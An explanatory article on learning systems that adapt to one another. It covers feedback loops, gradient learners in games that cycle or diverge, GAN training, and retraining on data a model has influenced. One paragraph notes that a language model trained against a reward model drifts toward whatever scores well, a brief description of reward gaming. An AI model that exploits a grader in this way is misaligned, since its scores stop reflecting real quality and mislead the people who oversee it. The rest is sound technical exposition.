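# How co-adapting learning systems influence one another: feedback loops, joint training and human oversight

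## What does it mean for learning components to adapt to one another?

Co-adaptation occurs when two or more learning parts of a system change in response to one another. It happens inside neural networks, whose internal units all adjust at once, and among trading programs that learn from prices their own trades affect. It also happens when developers train a language model against an automated grader, and when a device learns to read a person's brain signals while the person learns to control the device. Control engineers, machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists have all studied co-adaptation, often under different names, and all face the problem that a part that learns well alone may learn badly when other parts are learning too.

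Two learners that would each reduce an error alone can increase it when they both correct it at once. Suppose a cursor misses its target by a distance e, and a learner corrects the miss by k times e. The remaining miss is e(1 − k). If a second learner sees the same miss and makes the same correction in the same round, the remaining miss is e(1 − 2k). If k is 1.2, each learner overcorrects slightly. Either one alone multiplies the error by −0.2 every round, so a miss of 10 cm to the right becomes 2 cm to the left, then 0.4 cm to the right, and keeps shrinking. When both learners act, they multiply the error by −1.4 every round. The same 10 cm miss becomes 14 cm to the left, then 19.6 cm to the right, and after ten rounds the cursor is almost three metres off.

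A single learner of this kind converges for any k between 0 and 2, but the pair converges only for k between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, either learner alone would remove the error in one step, but together they move the cursor back and forth forever. Neither learner is solely at fault, because they are identical, each would have succeeded alone, and slowing down either one makes the pair converge (with fractions of 1.2 and 0.6, for example, the factor is −0.8, which converges). The sum of the two fractions has to stay below 2, so convergence depends on both learners.

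In control theory, Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, point out that when two systems feed each other, stability of both parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability of the whole. They also present the small gain theorem, which gives a sufficient condition. A component's gain is a bound on how much it can magnify a signal. If both gains are finite and their product is less than one, the connected system is stable, because a disturbance shrinks each time it travels round the loop. Many stable loops don't meet this condition. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, describe how, when two controllers act on the same process, switching on the second can reverse the sign of the first one's effect, so that an adjustment that used to push a measurement up now pushes it down.

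### The basic terms

A component is any part of a larger system that learns or adjusts, whether a module, a model, an agent or a person. A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which a component's output later changes its own input. Each learner in the cursor example is part of a feedback loop because its correction changes the error it observes in the next round.

A system runs in closed loop when its outputs affect its later inputs, as opposed to a test on fixed, recorded inputs. If an engineer tested the second learner on recorded misses from the first learner's solo run, every correction would look reasonable and the divergence would never show up. A similar problem arises with brain-computer interfaces, which record neural activity and use software, called the decoder, to turn it into cursor movements or words. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of the interfaces that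 produce speech, warns that offline analysis can overestimate performance, partly because it often relies on neatly segmented trials and leaves out the user's reactions to the output.

A fixed point is a joint state that the components' updates leave unchanged. For the two learners, this is zero error, because neither makes a correction when there is no error. A fixed point is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Zero error is a fixed point for every value of k, but it is unstable when k is above 1, so even a tiny error grows. More complex systems can also fall into lasting cycles or chaos.

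Feedback does not require learning. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) define it as a connection in which two changing systems each influence the other. One of their examples is the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine down. The governor's rule for adjusting the throttle never changes, but Åström and Murray warn that reasoning from cause to effect still becomes circular in such a system, so one has to analyse it as a whole.

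When a feedback loop contains one learning system, that system's decision rule changes as it learns. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which strains the applicant's finances, and the applicant defaults. If the bank retrains the model on that outcome, the model learns from a default it helped to cause. Acting on a prediction can also stop it from coming true, as a hospital that acts on a warning of readmission may prevent the readmission. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a lending decision can start several loops at once, by altering a person's creditworthiness, their credit score and the pool of people who apply next, and that these loops become coupled.

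Co-adaptation requires at least two learners that influence each other. One-way dependence is easy to mistake for it. For example, a team might train model B on the outputs of model A, which run slightly too high, and B learns to compensate. When A's owners later fix the fault, B suddenly performs worse, even though A never responded to B. The influence becomes reciprocal if A's owners then retrain A on data that B has shaped.

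Published work does not always keep to this distinction. *Becoming Team Members*, a paper on people and robots learning together, notes that authors often use "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" interchangeably, and that experiments described as co-adaptation often concentrate on making the robot adapt to the human. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Twenty showed adaptation in one direction and 23 showed none. Eleven of the 50 observed the partners for longer than a single episode. They chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these figures are not a count of the whole field, but they suggest that there is less direct evidence of two-way adaptation between people and AI than the popularity of the term implies.

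### How components learn

Most machine components learn by gradient descent. A neural network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a loss function measures how wrong the output is. For each weight, calculus gives a gradient: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and everything else stayed put. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

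w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cursor example is a simple case of gradient descent. Let the miss e be the gap between the target and the sum of the two learners' settings, and let the loss be half the squared miss. The formula then moves each learner's setting by ηe, so the fraction k in that example is the learning rate. The trouble arises because each learner's step is calculated as if everything else stayed put, but the other learner moves in the same round.

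Often nobody can supply the right answer for a network to match, but its results can still be judged. Reinforcement learning deals with this case. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. The rule it uses to choose actions, which is usually learned, is called its policy. In current systems the policy is typically a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected, commonly by gradient descent.

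Even a single agent of this sort trains in a closed loop, because its policy determines which situations it encounters and therefore what it learns from. A second learning agent also makes the rewards for the first agent's actions change over time. For example, a navigation program may correctly learn that the river road is the fastest way into town at eight o'clock. If a rival program then learns the same thing and fills the road with its own users, the first program's past experience becomes misleading, even though the roads have not changed.

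Components can adapt without any change to their weights. A language model with frozen weights responds differently when its context changes. The context is the text the model is given, which includes the conversation so far, a user's corrections, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. Clearing the context undoes the adaptation, whereas a change to the weights persists until further training alters it. People adapt through habit and skill. *From Neurons to Conversation* describes how users of a speech interface can learn to control even a decoder that stays fixed. They may change their timing, exaggerate the features the decoder picks up, or imagine the sounds of words instead of trying to articulate them. A system can therefore keep adapting after the machine's weights are frozen. For experiments, it also matters that a researcher can restore a model to an earlier copy and run it again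 but cannot do this with a person.

### Where co-adaptation occurs

In machine learning, "co-adaptation" most familiarly refers to units within a single network adapting to one another. Hinton and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, used the idea to explain why a large network trained on a small dataset does poorly on new data. A feature detector is an internal unit that responds to some pattern in the input. In the co-adaptations they wanted to prevent, a detector is useful only alongside several other specific detectors. For instance, one unit might learn to cancel another's mistakes on the training examples, but the cancellation may not carry over to new ones. Their remedy, dropout, randomly omits half of the detectors on each training case. Because the remaining detectors vary from case to case, each has to learn something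 useful across many combinations, which sharply reduces overfitting.

Dropout became standard practice, but its benefits depend on the setting. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that language models trained on a single pass over their data do better without dropout on language-modelling loss, a grammar test and question answering. At sufficient scale, models trained without it were also easier to edit after training. The paper's hypothesis is that dropout suppresses co-adaptation indiscriminately and leaves the network with several independent copies of each fact. Some co-adaptation may simply be a useful division of labour.

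Separate systems and agents can also become coupled, sometimes unintentionally. Drawing on experience maintaining machine learning systems at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "changing anything changes everything." A model mixes its input signals, so a change in one can shift the weight it gives to all the others. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) give the example of an edit as small as changing a feature's default value from 0 to −1. Combining several models doesn't avoid the problem. Sculley and colleagues explain that combinations often work well because their members make different mistakes, so improving one member can make the whole less accurate if its remaining mistakes overlap more with the others'.

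They also separated direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products to show on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving either one changes what visitors click, which changes how the other behaves. The systems can also have different owners, as when a bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model changes how a competitor's model bids. For direct loops, they suggest adding some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. They consider hidden loops harder, understandably, since neither team may know that the other system exists. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) later treated these loops as repeated learning in which the state of the environment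 comes to depend on the learner, contrary to the usual assumptions about training data.

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which is itself trained to score outputs in place of human judges. The language model shifts towards whatever scores well and may produce outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Developers can collect new human judgements on those outputs and retrain the reward model, which changes what scores well. Two agents in a game can adapt to each other without either having to be correct about anything, but a reward model's scores are supposed to reflect something outside the loop, and mutual adaptation alone does not ensure that they do.

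Brain-computer interface research has the longest explicit concern with co-adaptation between people and machines. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) recounts that patients in older experiments learned to perform a task through a fixed decoder, and that later work asked how the decoder should adapt, mostly without considering that the patient might be adapting too. The paper also notes that people and search engines learn to work together, though few would call it co-adaptation. Researchers now speak of a "two-learners problem", which De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, describes as a human and an interface each using shared information to adapt and improve their joint performance.

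In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) modelled the human and the machine as linear systems sharing one loss function, a more elaborate version of the cursor example. They found that the two could stall or get out of sync at some settings. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* addresses the assumption that everything else stays fixed by using a decoder update that allows for the user changing too. This improved joint learning in simulation.

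It can be hard to tell how much each component learned. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) examined an experiment in which people controlled an interface with muscle signals while its decoder adapted. Waggoner argued that the analysis recovers how the pair behaves but does not, in general, uniquely identify how the user adapts. A simple version of the same problem arises in the cursor example, where any two settings that add up to the target give zero error. The cursor could be perfectly accurate whether the person made nine tenths of the correction or one tenth.

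## When do learners that react to each other settle, cycle or diverge?

Mathematicians treat a group of learners as one system by combining all their settings into a single state. If the first learner controls a number x and the second controls y, the state is the pair (x, y), and each round of learning applies a rule that turns the current pair into the next.

Near a fixed point, a smooth update rule acts on small disturbances almost like multiplication by a matrix, the Jacobian. Its diagonal entries give the rate at which each learner's next setting changes with its own current setting, and the other entries give the rates at which it changes with the other learners' settings. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are the factors by which it multiplies disturbances in certain directions. If they all have absolute value below 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is stable. If any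 has absolute value above 1, almost every small disturbance eventually grows. A complex eigenvalue means the disturbance also rotates.

The two learners in the cursor example fail to settle because they overshoot (one eigenvalue is 1 − 2k), which smaller steps fix. Smaller steps may not be enough when learners cycle because each keeps reacting to the other's changes.

### Two opponents that never meet

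Circling tends to arise when learners have different objectives. Equilibrium in that case can be defined as a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices at which no player could do better by changing only its own. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the losing player would gain by turning its coin over, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, which is called a mixed strategy. For learners that move in small steps, the usual notion is a local Nash equilibrium, where no player gains from a small change to its own choice.

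The simplest version with continuous settings is the game f(x, y) = xy, where one learner adjusts x to make f smaller and the other adjusts y to make it larger. If y is positive, x should fall, and if x is positive, y should rise. Only at x = y = 0 can neither gain. When both follow their gradients with step size η, each round gives

x ← x − ηy
y ← y + ηx

If you square both new values and add them, the cross terms cancel, so each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by exactly 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a distance of 1 grows to about 1.64 after 100 rounds. Halving the step and doubling the number of rounds reduces the final distance to about 1.28, but the factor is above 1 for every positive η. The eigenvalues of the update are 1 ± ηi, so the pair rotates around the equilibrium while moving away from it.

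With infinitely small steps, the pair would travel round a circle forever. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that the pair drifts outward because each real step follows the tangent to the circle and so lands slightly outside it. They also recount an earlier proof that a broad family of learning rules moves away from equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, even if the players shrink their steps over time.

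The order of updates also matters. If the learners take turns, so that y responds to the value x has just taken, they no longer diverge but still never reach the equilibrium, because the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, and they circle it about once every 63 rounds. Bailey and colleagues proved the general version for two-player zero-sum games of this form, as long as the steps aren't too large.

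A little damping does get them there. Suppose each learner also pulls its own setting towards zero with strength λ:

x ← x − η(y + λx)
y ← y + η(x − λy)

Each round now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η². With η and λ both at 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, and a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.61 after 100 rounds. At this step size, a λ slightly above 0.05 would be enough to shrink the distance, but a λ of 20 would make the pair overshoot. Damping can also move the resting point. It doesn't here because the equilibrium is at zero, but in the game (x − 1)(y − 1), whose equilibrium has both settings at 1, the same damping makes the learners settle at about x = 1.09 and y = 0.89.

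A single learner descending one loss cannot circle like this if its steps are small. Every step lowers the loss, so the learner cannot return to an earlier point, where the loss was higher. With one loss, the Jacobian is also symmetric, because the effect of y on the gradient for x equals the effect of x on the gradient for y. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, which rules out rotation. In the xy game, one learner descends xy while the other descends −xy, so the two effects have opposite signs.

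*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) points out that separate learners regain this protection in a potential game, where all their gradients come from one shared function, even if they don't know what that function is.

### Generative adversarial networks

Machine learning researchers encountered circling when they trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks, a generator that produces data such as images and a discriminator that scores how likely an image is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its images. GANs became one of the dominant methods for producing realistic images, but their training often failed to converge.

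Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced GAN training to two numbers. The real data all sit at zero on a line, the generator outputs a single point θ, and the discriminator scores each point by multiplying its position by a slope ψ. Near the equilibrium, this behaves like the xy game. If the generator's point is to the right of the real data, the discriminator adjusts its slope to favour points further left, and the generator moves left. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the real data, so the generator overshoots. The slope then reverses, and the process repeats on the other side.

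Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous gradient steps move this pair further from the equilibrium at every learning rate. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by adding the error of a finite step to the continuous motion as an extra term, which is enough on its own to make neutral circling unstable. With alternating steps, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that most people who train GANs use alternating steps, although most of the theory concerned simultaneous ones.

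Mescheder and colleagues recommended a remedy that penalises the discriminator for a steep slope at the real data. In the two-number model, this penalty damps only one learner, which is enough to make both converge. It doesn't move the equilibrium, because the slope there is already zero. They proved that training with this penalty converges from starting points near the equilibrium under more general conditions, and they used it to train high-resolution image models with little tuning. Other popular fixes failed even on the two-number model. For example, Wasserstein GANs, which change how the discriminator measures the gap between real and generated data, did not always converge when the discriminator got a fixed number of updates per generator update.

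It is less certain how well the toy model explains the failures of large GANs. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that ordinary GAN training converges locally, with small enough steps, if the real and generated data are spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues reply that natural images probably occupy only a thin slice of the possible pixel arrangements, which makes them more like the toy model's data. Researchers had earlier measured eigenvalues in GANs close to the purely rotating case, where convergence can require impractically small steps. But Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that those measurements alone didn't establish whether rotation caused the instabilities seen in practice.

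### Where gradient learners come to rest

In the xy game, neither learner's loss curves in its own setting, so nothing pulls the pair towards the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, small gradient steps that start near a Nash equilibrium converge to it if each player's loss curves upwards in its own setting there. This guarantee does not extend to games with more players or only partly opposed interests.

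Learners can also settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose x minimises and y maximises f = x² + 2xy + y²/2. When both are zero, y would gain by moving in either direction if x stayed fixed. But when y rises, x falls in response, and once x has fallen far enough, y's gradient changes sign and y falls back. Both therefore converge to zero, even though zero is y's worst possible choice when x is zero. Mazumdar and colleagues show that whole families of games have such points. They regard convergence to them as undesirable because at least one player would move away if it were not following its gradient.

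Conversely, learners can avoid a genuine equilibrium. Suppose one learner controls x, the other controls y, and both minimise the same loss, x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. Neither can improve on zero alone, so zero is a Nash equilibrium. But the loss drops if x rises and y falls by the same amount, and gradient steps lead the learners away from zero unless x and y start exactly equal. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, with smooth losses and small enough steps, learners starting at random almost never converge to an equilibrium of this kind. They also sampled games in which several agents steer a shared linear system, a standard benchmark, and found that gradient learning avoids the global Nash equilibrium in many of them. When only one agent steers the system, the same method is known to find the optimum.

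Learners may also never settle. Mazumdar and colleagues note that a well-known electrical oscillator can be written as gradient learning between two players, and the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos, as gradient learning among three. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails even though the learning rule involves no randomness.

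### Cycles in games with a list of moves

Game theorists have known that learning might never reach equilibrium since Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1964, which Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player records the other's past moves and chooses the best response to that record. His game has three moves per player, much like rock-paper-scissors, and a single Nash equilibrium. Play that starts near the equilibrium spirals away from it and ends up repeating a loop of six joint choices. In longer loops like this one, even the average of past play may never settle.

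Players can do better when their learning cycles than when it settles. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe work on a three-player game in which the payoffs on a cycle could be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

Their own contribution is a test of whether a proposed cycle will last. It covers best-response dynamics, a continuous relative of fictitious play, and replicator dynamics, in which a player uses a move more often when it earns more than the player's average. The test computes the eigenvalues of a matrix and decides in polynomial time whether the cycle is stable, and the answer is the same for both dynamics. The game can also be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one joint choice to another whenever a single player would gain, or at least not lose, by switching. If no arrows lead out of a cycle in this graph, the cycle is always stable and no calculation is needed. This condition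 depends only on which outcomes players prefer, so small errors in the payoffs don't change the answer. Someone still has to propose the cycle, though, and the result covers two idealised learning rules rather than neural networks trained with noisy gradients.

A cycle is easy to miss in practice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, returns can stay flat, which looks like convergence, while the policies keep rotating. In the xy game with alternating steps, for example, the average payoff over a full cycle is close to its equilibrium value of zero, even though x and y keep changing. Detecting the cycle would require comparing the policies themselves over time.

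### What random games show

Shapley built his game to make learning fail, so it doesn't show how common failure is. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied that question by generating random two-player games with 50 moves per player. Their players keep a running score for each move. In each round, they shrink the old scores by a fraction α, which controls how fast they forget, and add what each move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. They then favour moves with higher scores, and β, the intensity of choice, sets how strongly.

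Learning usually settled when the games were close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. It often cycled or became chaotic when the players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated or only moderately opposed. The xy game helps explain why memory matters. Forgetting damps learning by pulling every score back towards zero, and its effect depends on how strong it is relative to the intensity of choice. In the most chaotic runs, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later surge again.

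The players' total payoffs also came in bursts separated by quiet periods, much like the volatility of financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that such bursts may be a general property of complicated games. That is reasonable, but the resemblance doesn't show that learning causes the bursts in real markets.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer then added more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). The payoff table grows so quickly that a game with ten players and ten moves each needs a hundred billion randomly drawn payoffs. They therefore simulated small games, such as three players with 20 moves, and used methods from statistical physics to calculate what happens as the number of moves goes to infinity. As players are added, the range of conditions under which learning reliably reaches a single fixed point shrinks towards nothing. In two-player zero-sum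 games, chaos appeared only as forgetting became negligible, whereas with three or more players it persisted over a range of forgetting rates. When players' payoffs rose and fell together, learners with long memories usually settled at one of several fixed points instead of behaving chaotically.

These results describe what is typical when the payoffs for different combinations of moves are drawn independently from a bell curve. They may not predict how a particular game will behave, because real payoffs usually have a structure that independent draws lack. If a seller's pricing program raises a price by one cent, its profit will probably change only slightly, whereas the payoffs of neighbouring moves in a random game are unrelated. Galla and Farmer argue that the results can be used to predict the behaviour of any particular game because its payoff table is a possible draw, but a possible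 draw need not be typical. For example, a potential game is a possible draw, and small gradient steps cannot cycle in it.

Even in very small games, the structure of the incentives affects whether learners settle. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) studied every type of game with two players and two moves, using a similar learning rule. Fast-adapting players end up in cycles or chaos if the best responses form a loop, as in matching pennies, and otherwise converge to an equilibrium. When players adapt weakly, they converge in all of these games, but to a nearly random mix of moves that may be far from any Nash equilibrium. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites a later study in which loops of best responses predicted failure to converge for six learning algorithms. Looking for such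 loops in a real system's incentives is therefore probably more informative than counting its players and moves.

Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values other researchers had fitted to human players in experiments, and concluded that people may learn near or inside the chaotic range. Most of those experiments used games with few moves, so applying the values to games with 50 moves is an extrapolation.

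Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, for almost any smooth dynamical system, one can build a payoff table in which replicator dynamics imitate that system as closely as desired. They demonstrate this by reproducing the Lorenz system, which is chaotic. The players in that game still achieve vanishing regret, which means that in the long run their average payoff is no worse than that of the best single fixed move. Learners can therefore score well on a standard measure of success while their behavior is chaotic. The theorem rules out any simple general account of how learners in games behave, but it does not establish how often the complicated cases arise.

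### Ways to make learners settle

One common strategy is to let one component learn much faster than the other. If the fast learner has almost finished responding before the slow one moves, the slow learner in effect faces a fixed response and can improve against it like a single learner. With damping on y alone in the xy game, y's best response to any x is x/λ, and a slow x facing this response shrinks towards zero. Without the damping, y has no best response because it can always gain by growing further. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate learning speeds on their two-number GAN, which also lacks a best response, and found that they did not help.

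The ratio of learning speeds can also decide which resting points are stable. In the game x² + 2xy + y²/2, which x tries to minimize and y tries to maximize, zero is stable when both learn at the same rate but unstable once y learns more than twice as fast as x. If x learns much faster than y, zero is the best y can achieve, given that x will always respond. So a point that is not a Nash equilibrium can still be a sensible outcome when one learner leads and the other follows, as in a Stackelberg game.

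In an optimistic update, each learner replaces the latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one, in effect assuming that the recent change will continue. In the xy game with η = 0.1, this shrinks a distance of 1 to about 0.61 in 100 rounds, almost exactly as the damping above did, without moving the equilibrium. In the picture that Bailey and colleagues use, the step now cuts inside the circle instead of following the tangent. They cite proofs that optimistic methods converge in zero-sum games. Outside zero-sum games, optimistic updates can backfire. Bielawski and colleagues cite a proof that an optimistic version of a standard learning rule is chaotic in coordination games, where the players' interests are aligned.

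Forgetting has more mixed effects than the random games suggest. Bielawski and colleagues modelled a large population of drivers choosing between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers take it. This is a potential game, so learning converges if the drivers adjust gently enough. If they react strongly, they overshoot, all leaving the busy road at once and crowding the other.

Suppose the equilibrium puts 40% of drivers on the first road. Traffic is then more predictable when drivers forget more quickly. If they remember everything, increasing the intensity of choice takes traffic through longer and longer cycles into chaos. If they discount the past by half each round, traffic at worst alternates between two states.

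However, forgetting also makes the resting point lose stability at a lower intensity of choice. Under the model's update rule, this happens at an intensity of about 8.3 with full memory and about 6.1 when drivers discount the past by half. Forgetting adds to the pull towards an even split, which suppresses rotation but makes overshooting worse. It also moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium. Raising the intensity of choice brings the two closer again, until the resting point becomes unstable. Bielawski and colleagues proved that a high enough intensity destabilises the system at any rate of forgetting.

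Optimistic updates are a special case of what control theorists call higher-order dynamics, in which a learner keeps extra internal variables, such as a running average of its past payoffs, and uses them to adjust its response. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) shows that these variables can help learners reach equilibrium, but only to a limited extent. The paper considers players who know only their own payoffs, and equilibria in which every move has some chance of being played. Ordinary gradient learning never converges to an isolated equilibrium of this kind from every nearby starting point, because the eigenvalues that govern its continuous motion add up to zero, so the motion cannot be towards the equilibrium in every direction.

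Players that start near the equilibrium can converge to it if their learning rule has suitable extra variables. Toonsi and Shamma proved that such a rule exists for every game with an isolated equilibrium of this kind, and that it still works if the payoffs change slightly. They also proved that every rule in the family they studied fails in some other game. A designer can therefore choose a rule that works for a known game, but not one that works for every game.

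Whether any learning rule could converge to an equilibrium in every game is still an open question. A 2023 theorem seemed to settle it by exhibiting a game in which no rule converges. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the theorem relies on a very strict definition of convergence and on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no games have. Without those conditions, one rule that always works is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But computing even the first step requires finding an equilibrium, and computer scientists believe there is no efficient general method for doing that.

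Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium has individual steps that are too hard to compute. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, they prove this for two families of rules and for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. They could not prove it in general, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to succeed. Even if the conjecture is false, a rule with easily computed steps might need exponentially many of them to reach equilibrium.

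## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

A model's training data can keep changing even when nothing else in the system is learning. When a bank retrains its lending model on loans that the model influenced, each change to the model changes the data, though the borrowers may follow the same habits throughout. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this loop its standard mathematical form. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

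Their theory rests on the distribution map, a function D that takes a model's settings, θ, and gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that deploying the model produces. The map stays fixed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment in this basic version has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. People can respond to a model, but they don't learn from one round to the next.

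### Stable and optimal models

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single data point. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

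Suppose a model forecasts a single number, θ. Half of the outcomes are unaffected by the forecast and equal 1, and the other half equal 1 + θ. The outcomes then have a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a variance of 0.25θ². If the loss is half the squared error, the best forecast for any fixed set of data is the mean of that data, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + 0.5θ. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and they approach 2.

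When the forecast is 2, the outcomes are 1 and 3. The forecast equals their average but misses each by 1, so the risk is 0.5. A forecast of 1 does better, because the outcomes are then 1 and 2 and the forecast is exactly right half the time. Its risk is 0.25, the minimum of PR(θ) = 0.5 − 0.5θ + 0.25θ². Retraining does not stay at 1, because the data that this forecast produces have a mean of 1.5. It converges to the stable forecast of 2, which has the same risk as the initial forecast of 0.

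The optimal model can also forecast the wrong probability. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

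"Optimal" therefore refers only to prediction error. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the model appears to have been right, and the loss does not reflect that the patient might have lived with treatment.

Stability is easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can test a model for stability by retraining it on only the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. Establishing that it is optimal also requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

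### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the model changes by one unit. This movement is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other. The curvature, γ, is the least rate at which the loss bends upwards as the model's settings change. The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the settings or the data change.

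Each of these assumptions limits one step in the loop. Low sensitivity means that similar models produce similar data, smoothness means that similar data produce similar gradients, and curvature means that a small difference in gradients shifts the best-fitting model only slightly. Together, the assumptions ensure that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

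In the forecasting example, raising θ by 1 moves half of the outcomes by 1, so ε is 0.5. Both γ and β are 1, and the distance to the stable forecast does halve every round. If people respond more strongly, so that the mean outcome is 1 + 1.2θ, the forecasts become 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. There is still a performatively stable model, at −5. Like every performatively stable model, it is a fixed point of retraining, but this one is unstable because retraining moves away from it from any other starting point.

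The direction of the response also matters. A traffic forecast can be self-negating, because drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy. If the mean outcome is 1 − 1.2θ, where θ is the forecast, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but averaging each retrained forecast with the old one converges quickly to about 0.45. Averaging doesn't stabilize the self-fulfilling case with a slope of 1.2, where smaller steps only slow the divergence. So ε < γ/β guarantees convergence, but some loops that violate it can still converge.

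Perdomo and colleagues also showed that no part of the condition can simply be dropped. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge however weakly the outcome responds to the forecast. Suppose the loss is yθ, the forecast θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is 0.01θ. When y is positive, the best forecast is −1, which makes y negative. The best forecast is then 1, which makes y positive again, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

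Similar trouble arises when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no forecast is stable. Institutions often act on cutoffs like this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold can receive extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. A tiny change in the model can therefore make a student's chance of graduating jump, which the sensitivity condition doesn't allow.

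Even when the condition holds, the stable model may not be close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the first forecasting example, the actual gap is 1 and the bound is 3, but forecasts between 0 and 2 can never be more than 2 apart. The bound becomes useful when the model's influence is weak.

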